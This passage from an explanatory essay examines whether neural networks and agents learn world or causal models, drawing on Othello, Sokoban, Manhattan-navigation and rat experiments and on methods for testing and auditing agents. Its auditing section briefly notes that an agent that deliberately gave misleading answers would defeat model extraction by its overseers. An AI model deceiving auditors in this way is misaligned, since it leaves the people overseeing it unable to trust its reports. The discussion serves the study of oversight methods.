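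To edit the network, researchers change the activations until the probe's output changes, then let the remaining layers run as usual. The most direct way to lower the score is to subtract a multiple of the probe's weights, (1, −2), from the activations. Subtracting 0.4 times the weights from (3, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), which lowers the score to −1 and changes the probe's output to "well". If the network's diagnosis also becomes "well", its later layers depend on what the edit changed.

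But the edit may not change the diagnosis. Suppose the later layers use only 2a₁ + a₂. That sum is 7 both before and after the edit, so the diagnosis stays the same even though the probe reads illness perfectly. A probe can therefore show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

A successful edit to a network's internal state shows that the output depends on that state in the cases tested, but the network may work differently in other cases. A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the edit may have produced activations that never occur naturally.

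### A record of the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to know the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in a board game from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 tournament games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't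 explain this success, because the network's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, like the one in the medical example, misread at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer misread only 1.7% of squares in the network trained on random games, but about 26% in an untrained one.

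To change the colour of a disc in the network's record, Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activations x to bring the probe's reading closer to the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the gap between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. When the researchers edited only one layer, later layers also used unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restored the old board. They therefore edited every layer from the fourth to the last.

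They tested this on 1,000 boards that can arise in play. Judged against the edited board, the network's original predictions contained 2.68 mistakes on average, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, because no training game could have included those boards.

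Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023 why the linear probes had failed. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, they found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black belongs to the player at one move and to the opponent at the next, so a linear probe can't read its colour the same way at every move. Linear probes for "player" and "opponent" worked, and a simple linear edit changed the network's predictions. A failed probe may mean only that researchers have looked for the wrong quantity. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with one layer.

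The result also holds for other kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report that they matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the features were very similar across models.

All these researchers mainly found a representation of the *present state*. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network records which discs each move flips, which is part of the game's dynamics. Editing the representation resembles turning over a disc by hand, and the network's predictions change accordingly, so this part of its processing does support interventions on the board. But nobody changed the rules, for example by forbidding players to trap discs diagonally, and the network has no input that could indicate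 such a change. The network is very accurate at one task in one environment, but the 2024 theorem requires much broader adaptation.

### Many small rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its record of the board and then using that record to predict legal moves. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues found evidence that the updating relies on many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and the opponent holds B4 and the player C4, then B4 changes hands. Their best guess was that the network has no single compact algorithm, though they could not rule one out.

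A network that uses local rules could still have a world model, because a causal model is itself a collection of separate mechanisms, one for each variable. It matters more whether the rules cover every case. In Othello, what happens to a disc depends only on the lines that pass through it, so a complete set of rules about lines would be correct on any board, including boards that cannot arise in play. Rules that rely on patterns common in the training games would fail when play becomes unusual.

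### Plans in a puzzle game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that chooses moves, whereas the Othello network only predicts them. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

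The agent learned by trial and error, with a model-free method, over 250 million steps. Its network has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the grid.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". They labelled the squares by watching what the agent did later in the level. Linear probes given only a square's own 32 activations predicted both facts far better than probes given the visible board. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid.

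To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for the move they wanted the agent or the box to make. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with figures for random edits of similar size in brackets.

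| What the edit redirects | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| The path of a box | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

In the published examples, after the researchers mark squares "never", the probes decode a complete plan along the long route, including squares that the researchers did not edit. This suggests that the edit changes the agent's plan and does not simply repel the agent from the marked squares.

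Making the agent wait before its first move also made its decoded plans more accurate. In some levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was fourteen squares long. One would expect this from a search that extends a route a few squares at a time.

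Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was solving them, which comes closer to the shifts in the theorems. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent formed another plan in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it changed its plan in only three of five examples. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often the agent adapts.

The probes decoded what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result, but not what would happen if it did something else, which a model of the dynamics has to contain. The agent's ability to reject unworkable routes suggests that it has some knowledge of this kind, and Bush and colleagues describe it as an "implicit" model of the environment. They did not identify a causal model that would predict the effect of any intervention on walls and boxes. The theorems don't imply that the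 agent has one either, because it missed some of the shorter routes and the 2025 theorem excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner.

### A street map judged from outside

Even a high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence of a model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal choice more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board.

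They therefore proposed two stricter tests:

- *Compression*: two sequences of moves that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: two sequences that lead to different states should allow different continuations.

They applied these tests to networks that give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-east. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

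The network trained on shortest routes seemed excellent. It found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, its turns were almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression. The network trained on random walks did almost perfectly on distinction but scored only 0.50 on compression. (The compression test is demanding. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the pair failed if the network gave any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the other route.)

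Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk network's directions. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when a direction didn't fit the map. The reconstructed map contained streets with impossible orientations, such as a "north-west" street that faced east, and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network's underlying model was incoherent.

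This might matter when a ride includes detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns chosen by the shortest-route network with other legal turns, the proportion of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid rides 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns, and 74% when they replaced three-quarters.

### The same map from inside

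Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. Comparing new activations with these averages identified the current position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

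Next they tested whether the network uses these directions. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its true position and added the one for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. If the network uses the recorded position, it should now choose the turn that would be correct from the other intersection. For 94% of intersections, it did so in more than half of the test scenes.

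They looked for streets in a similar way. They added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%. This is evidence of a model of the *dynamics*, because the network's internal state for one place, combined with a move, leads to its state for the place where that move would take the taxi.

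Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to the way the network stores positions. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from the closest other one, so activating one also activates the other about two-thirds as strongly. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which almost never occur in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

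The overlap does less harm than it could because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

The explanation also accounts for many failures on Vafa and colleagues' compression test. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, when the continuations led into the kind of ride where the network loses track of its position. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under severe detours from 63% to 72%.

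That reply about the map is persuasive, but only for one way of training. In the shortest-route network, the same method identified only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe for the streets found the correct next intersection only 24% of the time. (The linear probe's 91% is an average over positions on rides, so busy intersections may count for more.) Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for networks trained on efficient routes.

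Even in the reply, the random-walk network navigates unreliably. Supplying it with its correct position improved its performance, but more than a quarter of rides with severe detours still failed. An accurate map is not enough if the network often misjudges its position on it. Smaller networks trained on random walks navigated better than the large one, with success rates of about 78% under severe detours, although their maps were only about as accurate.

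The network does not meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem about agents with many goals. The theorem requires sequences of sub-goals, but this network can only receive a single destination, and it reached only 81% of destinations in one test. Every transition probability in this map is 0 or 1, so the theorem's error bound is zero. An outsider could therefore recover the street map exactly from the choices of any agent that met the theorem's conditions.

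A detour changes the taxi's route but not the streets. Nobody closed a street or told the network that one had closed, so the experiments don't show whether it could adapt its map. They also can't show whether it has learned a direction of causation, such as whether illness leads people to take painkillers or painkillers make them ill. The taxi's position and next turn determine its next position, and their order in time already shows which way the influence runs, as it does in Othello.

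### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, then tested whether it had learned the mechanism behind those paths. The network predicted the paths accurately. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already represented Newton's law of gravity should have needed little help with this task. The formulas the researchers found to match its predictions were physically meaningless and differed between samples of solar systems.

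The test shows that a network can predict accurately without being able to apply the law easily to a new task. The network may still have contained information about forces that it did not use during further training.

The result is less surprising because the first task could be done without the law of gravity. Planets repeatedly follow nearly the same ellipses, and an astronomer can extend an ellipse without knowing what causes it, as Kepler did before Newton. The law becomes necessary for predicting orbits after certain interventions. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, for example, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but a network that had learned only to extend ellipses would predict that the planet kept circling. Training that never includes such cases does little to make the network learn the law. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the theorems, which concern agents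 that already succeed after such changes.

Vafa and colleagues also concluded from tests on several kinds of task that networks tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. They treated this grouping as a shortcut used in place of a proper model. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the street network, alongside an accurate map. The grouping makes errors of position less damaging, so its presence alone does not show that a network lacks a model.

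### Large language models

Evidence of this kind is much scarcer for general-purpose language models, because nobody has a complete list of the states of the world that they describe. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study gave GPT-4, since superseded, small puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The model solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually accepted different further clues after each (its compression score was 0.21). The test examined only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the arrangements or failed to use its representation of them.

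Research on the models' activations suggests that the second kind of failure occurs. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues found in 2026 that language models can form representations of structure described in a prompt but sometimes fail to use them when needed.

### The effect of training on random actions

In both Othello and street navigation, the networks trained on random behaviour did far better than those trained on skilled behaviour:

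| Training data | State read correctly by a probe | Compression score | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, tournament games | 91% | 0.00 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 0.98 | 97% |
| Streets, shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Streets, random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The four networks have fairly similar probe accuracies, between 91% and 99%. But under detours, which in Othello replace the network's move with another legal move, two of them almost always fail and the other two almost never do.

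A likely reason is that random actions work like experiments. Data from a driver who always takes the shortest route contain no examples of what follows a wrong turn. The random data sets were also much larger, which may explain some of the advantage. It can't explain all of it, because the network trained on routes altered to imitate traffic had about ten times as many examples as the shortest-route network and did no better under detours.

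Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, varied the amount of randomness directly. The data came from simulated tasks in which several agents coordinate. In such data, a model can confuse the effects of actions with the agents' intentions. It might learn, for example, that a car should accelerate when the car beside it moves, when the real reason is that the light has turned green. Ghosh replaced a proportion σ of the experts' behaviour with random actions:

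P(action) = (1 − σ) × P(expert's action) + σ × P(random action)

As σ rose, a program for discovering causal graphs made fewer mistakes. The models trained on the data also predicted better when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, and their errors were up to a hundred times smaller when the agents were adversarial.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also tended to predict better, but this association disappeared when Ghosh compared models with the same σ. A model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph when both had the same data. An explicit graph did help when agents saw only part of their surroundings or moved into an unfamiliar layout, but a wrong graph was worse than none. The study shows that a model can predict the results of unfamiliar actions well without an explicit causal graph if its training data contain enough random actions. It doesn't show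 what an agent trained only to act would learn, because Ghosh built and trained these models to predict the environment.

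## What behavioural tests can show about a learned agent

Researchers who study small networks can read every activation and control all the training data, but an outsider testing an animal or a commercial AI system can usually only set tasks and watch. The theorems show which tasks would be informative, but they require far more tasks than anyone could run, so a tester has to choose among them.

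### Choosing the questions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its medical assistant has learned that illness leads people to take painkillers (Y → X). The assistant may instead have learned that painkillers cause illness (X → Y). Or it may have learned only the correlation from the painkiller survey, and treat every patient on painkillers as 70% likely to be ill, whatever has happened.

The tester begins by listing the variables that affect whether a diagnosis is right, including any common causes. She then works out what each version of the assistant would say after various interventions. The table gives the answers for a patient on painkillers or, in the first row, for any patient:

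| What the tester tells the assistant | Correlation only | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has stopped taking painkillers | Well | Well | Well |
| Everyone now takes painkillers | Ill | Ill | Well |
| A laboratory has made a random 40% of people ill and everyone else well | Ill | Well | Ill |

Stopping all painkillers can't distinguish the three versions because the result is the same under all three, but the other two interventions together can. If painkillers caused the illness, the laboratory's action would override their effect, and 40% of patients would be ill whether or not they took painkillers. If illness led to painkiller use, about 65% of the patients on painkillers would be ill.

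However, an assistant could also produce the answers in the last column by ignoring painkillers whenever somebody has interfered with them and otherwise relying on the survey. The tester can expose this crude rule by changing the laboratory's proportion until the diagnosis switches, as the outsider does in the 2024 proof. For patients on painkillers, an assistant that has learned Y → X should switch from "ill" to "well" when the proportion falls below about 26%, while one that has learned X → Y should switch at 50%. An assistant following the crude rule never switches, because it still uses the survey's 70%.

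Switching points also show how large the assistant's error is, which a single answer doesn't. In a good test, mistakes caused by ignorance lead to high regret. If everyone takes painkillers, wrongly answering "ill" produces a regret of only 0.10, so an assistant that always makes this mistake could still satisfy a loose regret bound. In the laboratory test, wrongly answering "well" for patients on painkillers produces a regret of about 0.31 per patient.

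The tester must also rule out prior exposure. If the training records included a ward where everyone took painkillers, the assistant could have learned the right answer there by counting outcomes. Testing combinations of interventions that never occurred in training reduces this risk, but it requires knowing what the training data contained, and testers of commercial systems often don't know.

### What a perfect score leaves open

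An assistant that fails 1% of a large family of shifts still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests drawn at random from that family. Even a perfect score on a random sample therefore does not establish the low regret under *every* shift that the theorem about imperfect agents requires. The failures might also have something in common, such as all involving patients who work in hospitals.

The sample covers only the variables the tester thought of, and it leaves gaps between the proportions she tried. Suppose that, in the original mixture of taking away painkillers and making everyone ill, an assistant says "ill" when the proportion for taking away painkillers is 0.60 and "well" when it is 0.65. Its switching point is between the two, which puts the probability of being well without painkillers between 0.77 and 0.83.

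Despite these limits, if the family is too large for the assistant to store every diagnosis, a perfect score on a random sample is good evidence that the assistant has some more compact way of working out its answers.

### Rats that hear a tone and rats that produce it

The best-known test of this kind on animals compares seeing an event with causing it. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) argued that rats can learn a causal model by passive observation and use it to predict the results of their own interventions. They claimed that the associative theories of the time, which explain learning by links between events that occur together, could not account for this.

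*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes six days of training in which rats experienced three kinds of trial, 24 times each. In the first, a light came on for ten seconds and a tone followed. In the second, sugar water followed the same light. In the third, a noise and sugar water arrived together. (The researchers swapped the tone and noise for half of the rats, and some heard clicks instead of seeing a light.) The first two kinds of trial were meant to teach the rats that the light causes both the tone and the sugar water.

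A lever then appeared in the cage for the first time. Some rats produced the tone with each press, and each had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same moments but could not control it. Other pairs heard the noise instead. The researchers counted how often each rat put its nose into the feeder.

If the light causes the tone, a rat that unexpectedly hears the tone has reason to think the light has been on, and so to expect food. A rat that has just produced the tone itself has no such reason. In the notation for interventions, the prediction is

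P(food | tone) > P(food | do(tone))

The noise is the control, because a rat that thinks the noise itself brings food should expect food whether it hears the noise or produces it. Without this control, a rat could pass the test by following the rule "ignore any sound you make yourself", which resembles the crude rule for painkillers.

As predicted, rats that produced the tone visited the feeder less often than rats that only heard it. With the noise, producing the sound rather than only hearing it made no reliable difference. The evidence for this contrast between the two sounds was borderline (P = 0.05) and came from 23 of the original 32 rats, after exclusions and equipment failures.

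A further experiment with 40 rats replaced the noise control with a group trained on a chain, in which the tone was followed by the light and the light by food. Producing the tone should not lower these rats' expectation of food, because the tone starts the chain. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, producing it reduced feeder visits in the common-cause group but not in the chain group. During the tone, however, rats that produced it visited the feeder less than rats that only heard it, and this reduction did not differ reliably between the two kinds of training. The chain group also made relatively few visits in the later period even when it only heard the tone, which left less room for a reduction.

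### Simpler explanations of the rats' behaviour

A rat pressing a lever can't easily have its nose in the feeder. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal Reasoning" in Rats*, repeated the experiments and found that rats visited the feeder less in conditions where they pressed the lever more. They concluded that competition between the two actions could explain the result.

Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that rats that pressed the lever to produce the noise still visited the feeder often, and that rats that produced the tone pressed about as much as their partners (21 presses on average against 19). But Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, reply that the original data don't show, for all conditions, how many presses occurred during the sounds. More seriously, they report that their group could not reproduce the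 crucial contrast between common-cause training and the controls, although they cite a 2008 study by Blaisdell's group as contrary evidence. If the contrast disappears, a rule of ignoring any sound they make themselves is enough to explain the rats' behaviour.

Dwyer and Burgess accept that competition between actions doesn't show that rats lack causal reasoning. They also rely on Morgan's Canon, a principle from 1894 that forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, but it isn't always clear which explanation counts as lower. Kutlu and Schmajuk, in *Classical conditioning mechanisms can differentiate between seeing and doing in rats*, show that a model built from attention and associations reproduces the whole pattern of results, including those for both controls. However, the model combines so many mechanisms that working out its predictions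 requires extensive simulation. Dwyer and Burgess themselves ask whether many low-level processes are simpler than a few high-level ones.

Sawa and Kurihara, in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, found no significant correlation between how often individual rats pressed the lever and how often they visited the feeder. They regarded this as indirect evidence that the two actions did not compete. The evidence is weak, because a more active rat may do more of both, which would hide any competition.

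In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) recorded the behaviour of 20 rats every tenth of a second. They confirmed that rats visit the feeder less during a tone that they produce by pressing a lever. But these rats had visited the feeder more than their partners just before the tone, and had begun to leave before they touched the lever. A lower expectation of food after the tone can't explain behaviour that came before it. Feeder visits also rose and fell in the same way around lever presses by the partner rats, whose presses had no effect. They explain the pattern as part of a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat searches a likely hole and then seizes a small object as if it were prey.

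Bowers and Timberlake also question whether the training could have taught the intended causal model. After the light, a rat got either the tone or the food, never both. A learner that took these trials at face value would conclude that the tone signals *no* food. And if the light causes both the tone and the food, a rat that sees the light is off should not expect food when it hears the tone, whoever produced the tone. (In the later experiments Blaisdell and colleagues removed the bulb before testing, which could have left the rats unsure whether the light was on.) Bowers and Timberlake suggest that rats might instead treat the light, tone and food as effects of some hidden cause.

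Their own experiment had no noise or chain group, so it doesn't test whether the feeding sequence explains the contrast with the controls. The contrast remains the best evidence for causal reasoning in these rats, but it is too fragile to settle the matter. A rat also loses almost nothing by checking an empty feeder, so even one with the right causal model has little reason to act on it.

### Language models and remembered answers

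A tester can describe an intervention to a language model in a sentence, which avoids most of the difficulties of testing rats. But prior exposure is a much greater problem with language models than with rats. A model may be able to answer whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude just by repeating text from its training data.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables was the cause in 97% of the pairs in a standard test set. They also found that the model could reproduce parts of the test set from memory. A high score could therefore reflect knowledge of the world, memory of the test, or both.

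A remembered causal fact still counts as causal knowledge, since doctors learn most of theirs from books. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a model trained on text from learning about causes, because text contains the results of many experiments. The important test is whether the model can use the fact in a new case. A model that has memorised "illness leads people to take painkillers" may still predict that someone taking painkillers is ill when everyone has been put on them.

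One control is to use invented variables. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues built CLadder, a set of questions based on causal models with known answers, and gave some of the variables nonsense names so that general knowledge couldn't help. Another control is to reword the questions. In separate work, Jin and colleagues trained language models to judge which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. The models did well on familiar wording but much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the sentences, which suggests that the models had learned features of the wording. Those models are several generations old, so the results show why the controls are needed but not what current models can do.

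A prompt that states the direction of causation tests only whether the model can calculate with a supplied causal graph. A stricter test would use two prompts with the same survey figures and invented names for painkillers and illness. One prompt adds that an outbreak in another town made more people ill and that painkiller use rose there too, while the other says that painkiller use there stayed the same. Given that one of the two variables causes the other, the model would have to infer from the first prompt that illness leads to painkiller use and from the second that painkillers cause the illness, because neither prompt states the direction. The tester then asks for the best diagnosis when everyone takes painkillers. The correct answer is "well" after the first prompt and "ill" after the second.

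A memorised answer can't be right for both prompts. Success on both would show that the model can infer the direction of causation from evidence in the prompt, but not that it learned a causal model of real patients during training. Testing for such a model requires real variables, which make memorisation harder to rule out. The tester can only look for combinations of interventions that nobody is likely to have written about.

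### Predicting an agent from its ordinary behaviour

A hospital may want to predict how its assistant will behave after a change that can't be tested beforehand. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far such predictions can be made from an agent's ordinary behaviour.

They assume that the assistant acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some causal model, which need not resemble anything inside it. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the assistant's decisions in the setting where it has been working, a condition they call *grounding*. The observer knows the utility and has records of the assistant's decisions and their results. The assistant must have tried every option.

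In one example, an assistant chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. Then doctors start giving patients a second drug that holds blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the assistant now prefer?

Two causal models fit all the records but give opposite answers. Both divide patients into five equally common types that nobody can observe directly. The table shows which treatment cures each type:

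| Type | Natural blood pressure | Cured normally by | Cured at level 1 by: first model | Cured at level 1 by: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| B | 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| C | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| D | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| E | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

In the first model, once blood pressure is fixed, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. The models agree about types A and B, who naturally have level 1, but disagree about the other three types, whom nobody has ever observed at level 1. An assistant with either model would have behaved the same way until now, choosing treatment 1 because it normally cures 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0.

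The records show that, among patients who naturally have level 1, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. These patients are 40% of the total, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the overall advantage of treatment 1. The other 60% could favour either treatment by up to 0.6. The assistant may therefore believe that the overall advantage of treatment 1 is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. This range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

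Let p be the proportion of patients who naturally have the level that the drug imposes, and let s₁ and s₀ be the cure rates among them. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and the assistant has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

p(s₁ − s₀) > 1 − p

With the cure rates in the example, p would have to exceed two-thirds. If p is one half or less, no cure rates are extreme enough. Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for what the assistant observes about each patient. They show that their condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for an option, some causal model fits the records and makes that option at least as good as the alternatives.

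If the observer and the assistant know that blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of records can rule out any option. Some information about the change helps. Suppose the assistant moves to an older population, where 90% of patients have level 1 instead of 40%, and nobody knows why. Among patients at level 1, the advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −0.55, compared with −0.4 when a drug holds everyone at that level.

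Relaxing the assumptions also widens the range. If the assistant's beliefs about the original setting can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), the lower limit falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the assistant pursues its own idea of recovery, which is guaranteed to agree with the official measure in only 90% of the cases that measure counts as recovered, the limit falls to −0.64.

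Knowledge of causal structure has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1 are then a fair guide to what will happen when the drug brings everyone to that level, so treatment 1 should cure everyone and treatment 0 should cure half. The observer can predict that the assistant will choose treatment 1.

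These limits don't conflict with the 2024 theorem, because the observer here sees only how the agent behaves without interventions, while the observer in the theorem sees how it responds to them. This difference suggests testing interventions whose effect on the agent's behaviour the observer can't already predict. For example, a single question about what the assistant would do with blood pressure fixed at level 1 would reveal which treatment it favours.

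Observing more of an agent's ordinary behaviour can't answer some questions. Bellot and colleagues consider a definition under which a decision is fair if the person affected would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that an agent's behaviour is always compatible both with the agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense and with it believing they are very unfair.

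### Extracting a model in order to audit an agent

An auditor who could extract an agent's model of its environment might be able to check the agent's plans before it acted on them. *General agents contain world models* proposes this use for its theorem, especially where an agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. The method requires only the agent's choices, so it works even if a company keeps the agent's weights private. The recovered model also becomes more accurate as the agent becomes capable of longer goals, which is when many safety concerns become more serious.

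The cost depends mainly on the number of states. For every combination of a state, an action and a next state, the published algorithm tries up to n goals, where n is the number of attempts in each goal. With A actions and S states, the total is at most

n × A × S²

With 50 attempts, 5 actions and 20 states, the auditor needs 100,000 goals. Repeatedly halving the range in which the switch must lie reduces this to about 12,000. But if a state consists of ten two-valued variables, there are 1,024 states and more than five million combinations, so the auditor would need over 30 million goals even with halving.

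An auditor concerned about a particular danger could test only the few transitions relevant to it. For example, she could estimate the probability the maintenance robot assigns to knocking somebody over when it pushes a door. But the theorem's error bound is weakest for rare events, and serious accidents are usually rare.

The auditor also has difficulty establishing that the agent meets the theorem's conditions. To measure its failure rate on a goal, she has to know how often the best possible policy would succeed, which requires a model of the environment. If she had an accurate one, she wouldn't need to extract the agent's. As a practical compromise, she can check the extracted model against a sample of real transitions. If it predicts those well, she has some reason to trust the rest of the model, though less reason where the environment is unlike the sample.

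The method can also miss things that the agent knows. Suppose the robot accurately estimates how often the door opens but makes mistakes when it compares long sequences of attempts. It will then switch at the wrong point, and the auditor will recover the wrong probability. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that probes might still find the accurate estimate in such cases. An agent that deliberately gave misleading answers would cause the same problem, because the auditor would recover a model based on those answers.

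Even an accurate transition function leaves out much of what an auditor wants to know. It predicts what would follow from an action but not which goals the agent will pursue, because the auditor supplies the goals during extraction. As in the ward example, it may also fail to show how the agent would respond to a change in its environment, so the auditor would have to test interventions as well.

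The most promising agents to test first are those already built to follow arbitrary sequences of instructions, because they accept the kind of goal that the algorithm uses. *General agents contain world models* suggests using the algorithm to debug such agents. In a simulator, researchers can also check the extracted model against the true one to see where it is wrong.

### Interpreting success and failure

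Suppose an assistant chooses well after many different interventions on every relevant variable, including combinations it has never encountered, and switches between options at close to the correct points. An observer may infer that its choices contain an approximate causal model of those variables, but not that it has an internal state for each one. Establishing that would require examining the assistant's internal workings.

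When an agent adapts to only a few changes, the observer should ask which rival explanations predicted failure. If the assistant still diagnoses correctly after everyone stops taking painkillers, the result rules out none of the three versions in the table. If it still diagnoses correctly when everyone starts taking them, the result rules out two versions, but not the crude rule. Success in a single new hospital may show only that the regularities the assistant relies on also hold there. That gives good reason to expect success in similar hospitals, but little reason to expect it after a change that breaks those regularities.

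Failure is harder to interpret than success. The assistant may lack a causal model, or it may have misunderstood the description of the change, calculated badly, or pursued a different goal. For example, Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on random walks through Manhattan and concluded from its wrong turns that its street map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in the network's activations. A tester can distinguish some of these explanations by repeating the question with the causal model stated in it. If the assistant now succeeds, it probably lacked the model or failed to retrieve it. If it still fails, the problem is more likely how it uses the information.

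The pattern of mistakes can be informative too. Suppose the tester varies the proportion of people whom the laboratory makes ill, and the assistant always switches at 50% instead of the correct 26%. An assistant that believed painkillers cause the illness would do this. So would one that had the right causal model but valued a correct diagnosis of "well" almost three times as much as a correct diagnosis of "ill". If the tester can rule out that preference, the consistent mistake is better evidence of a causal model, though a false one, than a patternless mixture of right and wrong answers would be.
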